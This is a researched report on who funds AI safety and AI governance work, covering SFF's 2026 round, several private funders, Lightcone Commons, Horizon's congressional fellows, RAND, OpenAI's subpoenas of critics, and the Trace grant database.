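Moskovitz's arrival explains most of the surprise. Tallinn's contribution is almost the same as the $34.33 million SFF recommended to him in 2025, and the application instructions for 2026 named him as the only funder. SFF also tends to underestimate its totals. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives totals and estimates for eleven rounds from 2019 to 2024. Eight totals exceeded the estimate, some only slightly, and none fell below it.

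Manifund calls the 2026 SFF round the first with more than one funder, but SFF's 2023 announcement lists the Future of Life Institute as a funder alongside Tallinn.

| Who recommended the money | Estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $10M–$20M | $13.49M |
| Freedom Track | $2M–$4M | $31.22M |
| Fairness Track | $2M–$4M | $8.02M |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | – | $10.40M |

Almost half the money came through the Freedom Track, but every recommender can fund any eligible application, including those unrelated to freedom. In 2025, Freedom Track recommenders directed $13.99 million, while applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million and those aimed at both freedom and fairness received $10.71 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The Freedom Track's total in 2026 is probably a better measure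 of how far the funders trusted its three members, who directed over $10 million each on average, than of support for freedom projects.

Two of the twelve recommenders in 2026 were anonymous, down from three in 2025. Some others identified themselves publicly. Shapira (2026) wrote in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* that he was on the Main Track, and in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428* the writer Scott Alexander mentioned his own role. Anonymity protects recommenders from applicants who would lobby or resent them. But the public can't check an unnamed person's conflicts of interest, and one recommender may direct more money in a few months than a small foundation gives in a year.

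Even insiders criticize the process. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a post by a 2026 recommender, calls it slow and bad for both applicants and recommenders. The recommender thought the decisions were moderately good, probably achieving over half of what a better system could with the same budget. Mowshowitz remains positive overall but says the number of applications was causing the process to break down.

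### Grants withdrawn and grants blocked

When SFF announced the round on 30 September, the total was $64.58 million. By 15 October it had fallen by about $1.45 million, and SFF warned that details might change again.

One public change came on 3 October, when SFF withdrew its recommendation to John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, because of public statements it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". He had already received a speculation grant, so the list, which no longer includes him, is an incomplete record of what the round paid for. The withdrawal probably explains only a small part of the $1.45 million, since SFF's recommendation for his research in 2025 was $258,000.

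The larger dispute is about proposed grants that never reached the list. In 2026 Survival and Flourishing Corp asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose benefits and harms people disputed. Four of the nine have been publicly named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. The company first told speculators and recommenders that this panel could approve or veto grants. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* now describes the opinions as non-binding and calls the earlier statement a miscommunication, for which the company's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, takes responsibility.

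The correction only partly settles the matter, because the company used the opinions to decide which grants to process and which to object to. Ashkie acknowledged that the company did not process some grants that evaluators had recommended, and that the episode caused delays and a backlash from some evaluators. The company says it doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. The first rule is easy to defend, but the second could exclude a peaceful protest group for being rude.

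The panel has a conflict of interest too. In 2025 SFF recommended $919,000 for FAR AI, $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, and about $1.06 million for the Center for AI Safety and its lobbying arm. At least three panel members have thus drawn on the same funding as the groups they judged. They may have given fair advice, but the public cannot see which grants they reviewed or how they voted.

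### What the published list shows

SFF's 2025 list gives the funder, the organisation, the sum from each track, the charity that receives the money and the purpose for each grant. Naming the receiving charity makes fiscal sponsors easy to spot. For example, the $371,000 for AI Lab Watch goes to Lightcone Infrastructure, so a reader who finds a payment to Lightcone in a tax return knows what it may have been for.

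The figures for each track can help readers check how conflicts of interest were handled. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were both Main Track recommenders in 2025. The institute was recommended for $1,607,000, of which $46,000 came from the Main Track and the rest from the Freedom Track. This is consistent with the rule that people cannot fund a group with which they have a conflict.

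The list also separates unconditional funding from conditional funding. All but $215,000 of the institute's grant was a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give. Matching pledges made up $9.71 million of the 2025 total, or 28%. The headline sums include these pledges, so they overstate what grantees could count on.

Because SFF publishes its grants, readers can also compare them with Tallinn's financial interests. He was an early investor in Anthropic, and Shapira describes him as one of its largest shareholders. In 2025 SFF recommended $548,000 for METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models. Money from a shareholder doesn't break METR's rule against funding from AI companies, but it raises a similar worry. However, Tallinn's stated priorities include liability laws, speed limits on AI training and off-switches, most of which would probably cost Anthropic money.

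The list leaves out recommenders' individual valuations and their reasons. Nearly every purpose it gives for a grant is some form of "general support". SFF also cautions that the list includes most but not all of its final recommendations, and that Tallinn might not complete some of them as grants. Tallinn also funds work that the list doesn't cover. He has promised at least $5 million for a prize to encourage AI laboratories to inspect each other's security, and up to $10 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons.

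### Longview, Astralis and Macroscopic

Longview Philanthropy, founded in 2018 by the barrister Natalie Cargill, designs giving strategies for donors who can give at least $1 million a year. Most of the money it moves comes from grants that these donors make on its recommendation, but it also runs its own funds.

Longview Philanthropy has published three different figures for the money it directed in 2025. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, an appeal for its Emerging Challenges Fund, says that it had directed over $50 million to more than 50 projects. A staff member's post gives over $60 million, and a job advertisement of August 2026 gives over $75 million. All three figures could be true, since each is a minimum and the first may date from before the end of the year. None comes with a list of grants that adds up to it.

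Longview's hiring materials set a target of $200 million for 2026, which Longview said would make it the field's second largest funder. Longview has since taken that page down, leaving only an archived copy, and the August advertisement is also gone. Manifund still uses the $200 million in its forecast, which is reasonable as long as readers know that Longview no longer displays the target.

Longview publishes little about its individual funds. It says its Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months. A private fund for research on whether AI systems could have minds no longer has a working web page. Longview is closing the Emerging Challenges Fund, which had received donations from about 2,000 people, while keeping private funds for donors who give over $100,000.

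Astralis Foundation pools money from "well over a dozen donors" and says none of them dominates. It concentrates on Europe and Asia, including China. Astralis names some grantees on its site, but its totals come from an August 2026 job advertisement that survives on another company's job board. According to the advertisement, Astralis had spent more than $30 million on over 15 grantees in its first 18 months, had "mobilized" more than $60 million so far in 2026, and planned to reach about $100 million by the end of the year.

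"Mobilized" could mean that donors had promised the money, that Astralis had received it, or that grantees had received it. The same advertisement included a goal of making $100 million in grants in 2027, which suggests that the 2026 figure may measure something other than grants. If so, the $100 million for Astralis in Manifund's table is too high an estimate of its 2026 giving.

Two of Astralis's named grantees, the Singapore AI Safety Hub and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, also appear on SFF's 2025 list. SFF recommended $336,000 for the first and $400,000 for the second. Astralis may have given either of them far more, but it does not publish grant amounts.

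Macroscopic, founded in 2019, makes its own grants and may advise donors who want to give over $1 million to its causes. Its AI work covers preventing misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. Its grants range from $100,000 to $15 million. The $100 million ceiling for 2026, which covers all its causes, comes from its own grants page, and the $30 million figure for 2025 comes from a forum's topic page. Anyone tracing its older grants also has to search for its two earlier names, Center for Emerging Risk Research and Polaris Ventures.

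| | What it publishes itself | Totals from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| SFF | Recommended grants with amounts, and totals for each round | None needed |
| Longview | A minimum total for 2025, and a count of one fund's grantees | Over $75M for 2025 (advertisement since removed); $200M target for 2026 (page since removed) |
| Astralis | Names of some grantees | Over $60M by August 2026, about $100M planned (job advertisement) |
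| Macroscopic | A ceiling for 2026 and a range of grant sizes | $30M for 2025 (forum page) |

Job advertisements are weak evidence of an organisation's budget. An employer has a reason to quote its largest plausible figure to attract good candidates, and it can delete the page once it fills the job. But it would have to explain any wild exaggeration to the people it hired, so these figures are probably of the right order of magnitude.

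### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons, launched in July 2026, opens a version of the S-process to more donors. Its operator, Lightcone Infrastructure, also runs the discussion forum LessWrong and helped build SFF's software. Funders can see applications and most evaluations before committing any money. They can then follow one or more evaluators or choose projects themselves.

The main change is in how costs are split when several funders like the same project. In the launch post, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), its creator Oliver Habryka gives the example of one funder willing to give a project up to $100,000 and another willing to give up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 in proportion to their total budgets, and the second funder pays the last $50,000 alone. If the first had a budget of $3 million and the second $1 million, each would pay $75,000. This gives funders less reason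 to wait for somebody else to pay, though a funder could still gain by pretending not to be interested.

Habryka first expected the round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. By 1 November the forecast was about $45 million, and no results had been published. That day one grantee, the forecasting site Manifold Markets, said the funders had agreed to give it $275,000. By 14 November Lightcone Commons had announced that the first round's grants were decided and had posted a report on them.

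The growth in the forecast is hard to trace to particular donors. The launch post's tentative list adds up to about $24 million, which leaves some $21 million of the $45 million unexplained. The funders on that list may have raised their contributions, or others may have joined. Funders promise to pay within two months of the final decision, and they can pay from a donor-advised fund, an LLC or a bank account. A single grant could therefore arrive in several payments, some of which would never appear under the donor's name in a public record.

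Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, and the platform takes 3%. On $45 million, the 15 evaluators would share $900,000, or $60,000 each on average, before any discounts for large donors. That pays for more careful work than SFF's 30 hours allow, but it also gives evaluators a reason to impress funders and to favour giving now over waiting.

Lightcone Commons, unlike SFF's operating company, gives evaluators and funders no way to block one another's grants, though it may itself refuse to handle a payment. This protects unpopular projects, but it also removes a check on bad ones. Nathan Young, one of the evaluators, worries about a return to the loose grantmaking of 2022, when the Future Fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave out money quickly through many independent regrantors. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) asks which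 grants from that period were the most harmful and how Lightcone Commons could do better.

### Reasons for privacy

Longview, Astralis and Macroscopic do not appear to have explained publicly why they keep most grants private, but people who work with similar donors have offered reasons. Mowshowitz writes that newly rich donors, if they are wise, will fear that looking for places to give will ruin their normal friendships and conversations. Someone known to be giving away $50 million can no longer tell who is being honest. More such donors are likely to appear as staff at AI companies sell their shares, and some might give nothing if their gifts had to be public.

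Candour is another reason. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) gives its author's views on dozens of charities but silently leaves out those his full opinion would not help. A private adviser can tell a client that a charity's director is incompetent. Habryka similarly complains that funders who give publicly often police their grantees' associations to protect their own reputations. An anonymous donor has less reputation to protect and may be braver.

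These are good reasons to hide donors' names and advisers' frank opinions, but much weaker reasons to hide grants. Longview could publish each grant's recipient, amount and date without naming the client or explaining the choice. It could leave out grants whose disclosure would put someone at risk, as Coefficient Giving does, and those where a client is the only plausible donor.

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, is more open. It described its AI work in the first half of 2026 as five grants in two areas, one of them helping public bodies test advanced models.

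Secrecy also makes it harder for funders to coordinate. If a policy group needs $2 million and Longview's clients have privately promised $1.5 million, another donor who doesn't know this may give $2 million that would have done more elsewhere. Funders can ask each other privately, and the larger ones probably do, but a newcomer may not know whom to ask. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) helps newcomers by listing recommendations beyond what Tallinn funded, so other donors can use the recommenders' work without hiring an adviser.

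The public's main objection is about influence. Longview has supported advocacy on US policy, and Astralis funds work on AI governance in Europe. Astralis says it takes no money from major AI companies, their employees, governments or political parties active in AI policy. This rule is stricter than most funders', but Manifund's summary of it doesn't mention outside investors in AI companies. An investor like Tallinn might therefore be allowed to give, and only a list of donors would show whether one has.

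Applicants have a more practical complaint, that a researcher without contacts may never learn that money was available or why it went to a rival. The Astralis Foundation takes no unsolicited requests, Macroscopic doesn't answer most proposals, and Longview finds most projects through its own research. Astralis and Macroscopic made an exception with a joint call for work on how middle powers can help make AI safe. They offered grants mostly between $100,000 and $2 million, and the first application should take under an hour. They promised decisions within eight weeks, or by 18 December 2026 for those who applied at the October deadline. Publishing the winners and amounts would give outsiders their first itemised record of about $10 million of this money.

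## Congressional AI fellows: a published grant and a dispute over influence

Most of what Longview's clients pay for is not public. By contrast, Open Philanthropy's support for the Horizon Institute for Public Service was public by 2023, though people still argue about what the money bought. Horizon, a Washington nonprofit, trains experts in AI and biotechnology and pays them to work for a year or two in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.

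Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows had gone to the House Science and Senate Commerce committees, the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and think tanks such as the RAND Corporation.

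### From donor to Senate office

Horizon's founders ran the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they had a legal entity that could pay salaries. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first cohort. Its spokesperson, Mike Levine, would not tell Politico how much it had spent since then. Horizon's executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, did not answer a question about how much of Horizon's budget still came from Open Philanthropy.

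Tax returns later showed some of Horizon's funding. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile based on those returns, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. The largest was $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023. On the usual timetable, the foundation's return for that year was not due until May 2024, seven months after the article.

A larger sum, about $17.7 million, came through donor-advised funds, so its donors are unnamed. Tuna and Moskovitz may have supplied much of it, since Coefficient also gives through such funds. Open Philanthropy's donors provided between 40% and 98% of Horizon's recorded funding, depending on how much of this sum came from them.

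The stated purposes of the grants provide very little information. National Philanthropic Trust listed its $7.5 million under "Health", and Silicon Valley Community Foundation listed its $6.5 million under "Education". Only one of the 13 grants mentions AI in its stated purpose. That grant, $104,741 from the US arm of Giving What We Can, was about a third of one per cent of the money.

| Step | What changes hands | What the public can learn |
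|---|---|---|
| Tuna and Moskovitz to Good Ventures | Part of their fortune | The foundation's return must name its contributors |
| Good Ventures to Horizon | $11.8M in 2023 | Recipient and amount, with the purpose "general support" |
| Donor-advised funds to Horizon | $17.7M over three years | Host charity and amount, but no donor |
| Horizon to the fellow | A salary | The fellow's name and placement, on Horizon's website |
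| Fellow to the office | Research, advice, help with bills | Only what the office chooses to say |

An office that takes a fellow knows that Horizon pays the salary, but Politico's reporting does not establish whether each office also knew who funded Horizon. An aide could have found out, because the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* named Open Philanthropy as the initial funder when Horizon was a year old. But David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that using Horizon looked like an attempt to mask the program's ties to Open Philanthropy, and he called for full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

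### What the critics feared

The first objection was that one donor's view of AI had gained privileged access to Congress. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that a focus on existential danger would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, pointed out that Congress rarely stays focused on a technology for long. If it passes only one AI law in a decade, a fellow who helps choose its subject has a lot of influence.

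Venkatasubramanian also asked what the predictions of catastrophe were based on and how likely they were. A commenter in the forum thread *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA* replied that effective altruists had written at great length on those questions. Open Philanthropy was closely aligned with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. The literature does exist, but most congressional aides won't have read it, and its quality doesn't settle whether a donor should pay someone to bring its conclusions into a Senate office.

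The second objection was that licensing would benefit companies with ties to Open Philanthropy. Raji argued that only a few companies could cope with a licensing system, so it would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's senior program officer for AI governance and policy, was one of Anthropic's four board members, though Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. Sam Altman had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016.

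Levine replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden the richest companies and leave smaller developers alone. Both sides could be right about different start-ups. If a licence were required only for models that cost over $100 million to train, a start-up with a $5 million model would gain an advantage over OpenAI, while one raising its first $100 million to catch up would face a new obstacle. OpenAI's Altman had urged Congress to require licences, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed them because they looked "like picking winners".

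Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". That goes too far, because a foundation supplied the money. None of the 11 funders in Grantable's list is an AI company, although a donor-advised fund could hide a gift from an AI company executive. Stretton's proposed rule makes more sense. It would bar fellows from working on issues in which their funders have a policy interest, and from drafting laws that could enrich their backers. A Horizon fellow could then have worked on broadband but not on AI licences, which would defeat most of the purpose of hiring an AI expert.

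The licensing plan does not seem to have become law. In *The Flood*, an essay on AI safety money in politics, Leicht describes US policy in 2026 as "a licensing regime by executive fiat", with Congress absent. The critics may have been right that licensing was coming, but if Leicht's description is fair, it came from a White House hostile to Open Philanthropy and its circle rather than from the Senate offices with Horizon fellows.

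### Do the replies hold up?

Zwetsloot told Politico that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that Horizon did not direct fellows to particular offices. The published process mostly supports the second claim. According to Opportunity Desk (2025), fellows in the 2026 cohort trained part-time from January to March, and Horizon then introduced each of them to possible hosts in April and May. An office has to make an offer and the fellow has to accept it. But Horizon selects the fellows, teaches them about the AI and biosecurity debates, and makes the introductions, so it still has considerable influence over which fellows work in which offices.

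Both organisations also denied screening applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. In an August 2022 document, however, Open Philanthropy said the program would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. By the time Politico published its article, the language was no longer on Horizon's page about the fellowship.

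Most fellows can end up sharing a view even if nobody screens applicants for it. Suppose 60 of 100 equally qualified applicants came to AI policy because they fear a catastrophe. If Horizon ignored their opinions and chose 20 people, about 12 would probably share that fear. The choice of subjects has a similar effect. Most early fellows worked on AI or biotechnology, the two technologies that Open Philanthropy most associated with catastrophe, and only one worked on space.

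Horizon has since found partners on the right. Harvard University's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026) advertises a workshop that Horizon runs with the Foundation for American Innovation, whose own programmes include a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship. This diversifies the network's party politics more than its funding, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund has also backed the Foundation for American Innovation.

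Politico reported no case in which Open Philanthropy told a fellow what to do. Levine said Open Philanthropy had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, even while Horizon's founders were its consultants. Heinrich's office said senior aides always supervised its fellow, and Young's said its biosecurity fellow had little to do with AI. Blumenthal's spokesperson said the senator made his own decisions but would not say whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Two fellows, from the offices of Rounds and Heinrich, attended a closed Senate meeting on AI with the heads of the largest technology companies.

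Fellows may have reasons to please a funder even if it never contacts them. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable assessment for donors, reports that every fellow who had completed the programme stayed in policy or public service. Many of their obvious next employers, including RAND and Georgetown's CSET, have received money from Open Philanthropy. A fellow who thinks the fear of runaway AI is nonsense might hesitate to say so before applying for a job at one of them. The worry is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it, for example by comparing what fellows wrote before, during and after their placements.

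The argument that Congress lacks technical staff is much stronger, and Politico found critics who agreed with it. Zwetsloot said he hoped fellowships like his would one day be unnecessary because offices would have their own experts. For now the programme is growing, with more than 80 fellows since 2022, placements as high as the White House, and another 35 fellows in 2026, according to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate*, a job advertisement from early 2026. TechCongress, an older fellowship, sent 16 fellows to Capitol Hill in January 2026 (TechCongress, 2026).

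Levine and Zwetsloot cited TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) as other groups that pay for congressional fellows. But *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, Impala's profile of Horizon as a grantmaker, lists grants from Horizon of $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS. Both groups have many other sources of experience and support, and the grants may be later than the interview, but Horizon now helps fund some of the alternatives to itself.

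Horizon's defenders also say that congressional offices need experts to stand up to a much richer industry. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* puts the funds of Leading the Future, a pro-industry campaign group, at $100 million. The group's donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In 2026 it spent more than $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI safety law, in a congressional primary.

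Open Philanthropy's spending is not tiny by comparison. The grants Politico listed for CSET, RAND and the first Horizon cohort add up to about $115 million between 2019 and 2023. Industry almost certainly spends more in total, because it has many other channels, including its own lobbyists. But fellows work in Congress, which gives them more direct access to members than a campaign group that has to buy advertisements and hope a member notices.

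Some industry money now goes to safety candidates too. Anthropic employees had given more than $880,000 directly to political campaigns by the end of March 2026, and Bores appeared to be one of the candidates they backed, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

RAND received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy in April 2023 for work on risks from advanced AI, and another $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend both grants. In September he also became one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board too, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

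In the month of the first grant, the RAND scientist Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network. He wrote that about 40 congressional staffers from both parties had already received it, and asked the recipients to keep the document and its author's name off the public internet. RAND told Politico that he made the request because the plan was not final, and that strict rules prevented funders from influencing RAND's analysis. In September Alstott testified to a Senate panel about existential risks from AI. Senator Mitt Romney said testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

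In 2023, an aide could have heard about catastrophic risk from a Horizon fellow in the office, a RAND witness at a hearing and a CSET report, and taken them for three independent opinions without knowing that they shared a funder. The opinions may have been independent, since CSET said it had complete discretion over its research and some of its staff concentrated on present harms. But the aide needed to know about the shared funder to judge how much weight to give their agreement. A line about funding at the top of each report and piece of testimony would have been enough.

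Politico's follow-up article *DC vs. Silicon Valley* listed the policies that effective altruists and their allies were promoting in Washington, from new reporting rules for advanced models to a complete pause. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that included such a reporting rule, requiring developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. In December Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in drafting the order, citing a recording of a RAND meeting and a researcher who knew about the drafting.

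This is better evidence of influence on policy than anything reported about the fellows, because it connects a grantee to a specific document. What the grants contributed is still hard to tell. Matheny and Alstott had both worked in the Biden White House before they went to RAND, so officials might well have called them without the grants. The order also did not adopt the licences in Alstott's plan, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

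### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

The best-known critics in 2023 were academics who wanted stronger rules on present harms, but by 2025 the loudest critics wanted fewer rules. In *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Roytburg (2025) reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's AI and crypto czar, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" backed by $1 billion. Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups and traced much of their funding to Moskovitz, Tallinn and a few others.

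The sum is believable, given Coefficient's size, but the conclusion Sacks drew from it is much weaker. He cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in many ways besides their philanthropy, including in what people can safely tell a pollster. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs. If donors had manufactured the public's distrust, people would probably repeat the donors' main fear, which is extinction.

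Open Philanthropy answered that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and that leaders in both parties saw the risks. The attacks continued after it changed its name. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) described the administration's campaign against effective altruism and quoted critics who called it a distraction from growing public concern. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) made a similar charge against groups that warn about AI.

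Some of these investigations report real funding links alongside much weaker ones. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* examined two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, that helped organise a July 2026 open letter in which 1,300 employees of AI laboratories called for a slowdown. It correctly treats Encode's funders as relevant. But it also counts as a funding link a Guidelight leader's donation to a political committee that gets most of its money from a group funded mainly by Anthropic. The donation went to the committee, so it doesn't show that Anthropic paid anyone at Guidelight.

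Leicht, who wants more safety money in politics, warns that donors can cause this backlash themselves by giving "too narrowly and visibly", which unites opponents and raises suspicion. Leicht recommends funding a wider range of organisations, including ones that disagree about tactics. The Horizon case suggests that if donors hid the money instead, journalists would eventually find it and report on the secrecy too.

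### OpenAI's subpoenas

On the evening of 19 August 2025, a man brought legal papers to the home of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. The group had published a 50-page report on OpenAI's history (Field, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, 2025). At least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI received subpoenas around that time (NBC News, *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits*, 2025).

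The subpoenas came out of OpenAI's court fight with Elon Musk. OpenAI executive Jason Kwon said the company wanted to know whether competitors were backing the groups, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Kwon said Encode had sided with Musk in the case and that it was normal for a sheriff to deliver subpoenas.

Encode's Nathan Calvin called the lawsuit a pretext for intimidating critics. The blog post *OpenAI #15* reproduces a statement in which he said that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to its staff. Calvin accepted that OpenAI might have asked about Musk and Encode's funders in good faith. But OpenAI also demanded all of his private communications about SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblowers at large AI companies. Johnston had to produce communications with journalists.

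OpenAI had some reason to ask about Musk, since an organisation that joins a lawsuit on one side should expect questions about its ties to that side. Messages about a state bill are much harder to connect to those ties. The Stanford Review identified two of Encode's supporters, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, from Encode's public disclosures. Musk's 2015 gift to the institute is about the closest link in the public record, and it is a poor basis for suspecting that he controlled Encode a decade later.

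Publishing a list of funders would have satisfied the legitimate part of OpenAI's inquiry at almost no cost. Without such a list, a group with a single employee may have to hire a lawyer to respond to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A donor considering a $20,000 gift to a watchdog might give anonymously, or not at all, if the gift could end up in a court file. In 2026 The Chronicle of Philanthropy listed the subpoenas among the reasons nonprofit and foundation leaders were still uneasy about OpenAI.

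### What Congress is investigating

Congress has taken a strong interest in who pays for AI advocacy, mainly when the money may be foreign. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) blamed Chinese state media, a network tied to the Shanghai-based businessman Neville Roy Singham, and foreign billionaires for parts of the campaign against AI. In July, six House members relied on it when they asked the Justice Department to investigate. Their letter, from Representative Gooden's office (2026), does not mention Horizon or Open Philanthropy.

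In September the chairmen of two House committees asked the Treasury and the IRS whether donor-advised funds or other intermediaries had hidden foreign funding for opposition to data centres. RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026), a sympathetic account in a conservative outlet, reports that the chairmen wrote that Singham's network had moved $278 million to American advocacy groups through shell companies and an anonymous donor-advised fund. OpenAI had found Chinese accounts using ChatGPT to write posts against data centres, but it did not describe ordinary local opposition as foreign.

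The inquiry could still affect domestic AI funders. If Congress made donor-advised funds name the donors behind large grants, the public might learn who gave more than half of Horizon's recorded money. Members of both parties were also interested in a broader change, redesigning Form 990, at a House hearing in February 2026, according to EY's *Ways and Means holds nonprofit hearing* (2026). The House Oversight Committee has also opened an investigation into conflicts of interest involving nonprofits, but the letter described in Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO* went to Altman and concerned his personal investments.

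There is little sign that fellowships and think tanks now have to disclose more than in 2023. Horizon publishes its fellows' names and accomplishments. Adding who paid for each placement and which bills the fellow worked on would answer most of Skaggs's complaint. Representative Lance Gooden's Think Tank and Nonprofit Foreign Influence Disclosure Act would make organisations reveal large gifts from foreign governments and political parties, according to his office's *Gooden Calls for DOJ Probe into Foreign Influence of U.S. AI Policy*. The act would not require RAND or Horizon to disclose any money from Good Ventures, an American foundation.

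## How to build and check a record of AI governance grants

No law requires think tanks or campaign groups to list all their funders and each funder's gifts in one place, so outsiders have to compile the list from tax returns, funders' databases and press releases. In August 2026 Manifund launched Trace, a free database that compiles much of this information for AI safety. At launch it covered more than 4,500 grants worth $2.8 billion, from over 700 funders to over 1,800 recipients, according to the launch post, *Announcing Trace*.

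### What Trace covers

Trace collects most of its data automatically. In late August its source list had 25 entries, two of which were only planned. The sources include IRS tax filings, disclosures by recipients, an archived copy of the FTX Future Fund's website, and the public grant lists of Coefficient Giving, SFF and the OpenAI Foundation. Users can search by funder, recipient or cause, send in corrections, and download every grant. Manifund has waived copyright in the compilation, so anyone can copy it and build a better version.

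By 1 November Trace had grown to $3.5 billion and more than 4,900 grants. The 400 or so additional grants added about $700 million, an average of about $1.75 million each, which is nearly three times the average at launch. A few very large grants could explain this, and so could new estimates or old grants that Manifund had previously missed. The database's growth is therefore a poor measure of growth in giving.

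Manifund warns that AI assigns most of Trace's subject tags and may get them wrong. The AI could reasonably tag Ford's support for the AI Now Institute's research on concentrated power in the tech industry as competition policy. Anyone looking for AI governance grants should therefore search Trace by name first and use the tags only to find further candidates.

Manifund also estimates how much is given by funders that don't report their giving, and labels these figures as estimates. It cites the title of an essay, "If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics", to defend the practice.

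Trace's coverage is probably much weaker for grants in the rights and democracy tradition. Most funders on its source list focus on catastrophic risk, and the list has no dedicated feed for Ford, MacArthur, the Omidyar Network or the European AI & Society Fund. Trace can still pick up grants from the three American funders through IRS filings or recipients' disclosures. The European fund files no US return, so the IRS feed could at most show what its American members paid to its host in Brussels.

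The source list doesn't show how many of these grants Trace holds. A reader can check by choosing a recipient whose grants are known from other records and searching Trace for each one. AI Now is a good choice because most of its money comes from funders without a feed. The table further down lists 16 awards to AI Now, worth $7.9 million. If Trace had only the seven that recent tax filings list under AI Now's name, it would hold $1.6 million, or 20% of the money.

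### How much an estimate can carry

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes quick grants with money from several donors. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, founded it in 2023. An unfinished note by Manifold (2025) describes the donors as individuals who give between $100,000 and $10 million a year. The fund publishes no full list of its grants. Trace estimates that it has given $47 million, but itemises only 9% of that.

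The itemised part probably comes from the fund's account on Manifund's platform. According to Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*, that account has given $4,602,568 to 46 projects. Trace has 49 records for the fund. If 46 of them are these projects, the other three total more than $42 million. Those three may each be a lump sum for a single year, since Trace's estimates are $15 million for 2025 and $25 million for 2026, which leaves $7 million for earlier years.

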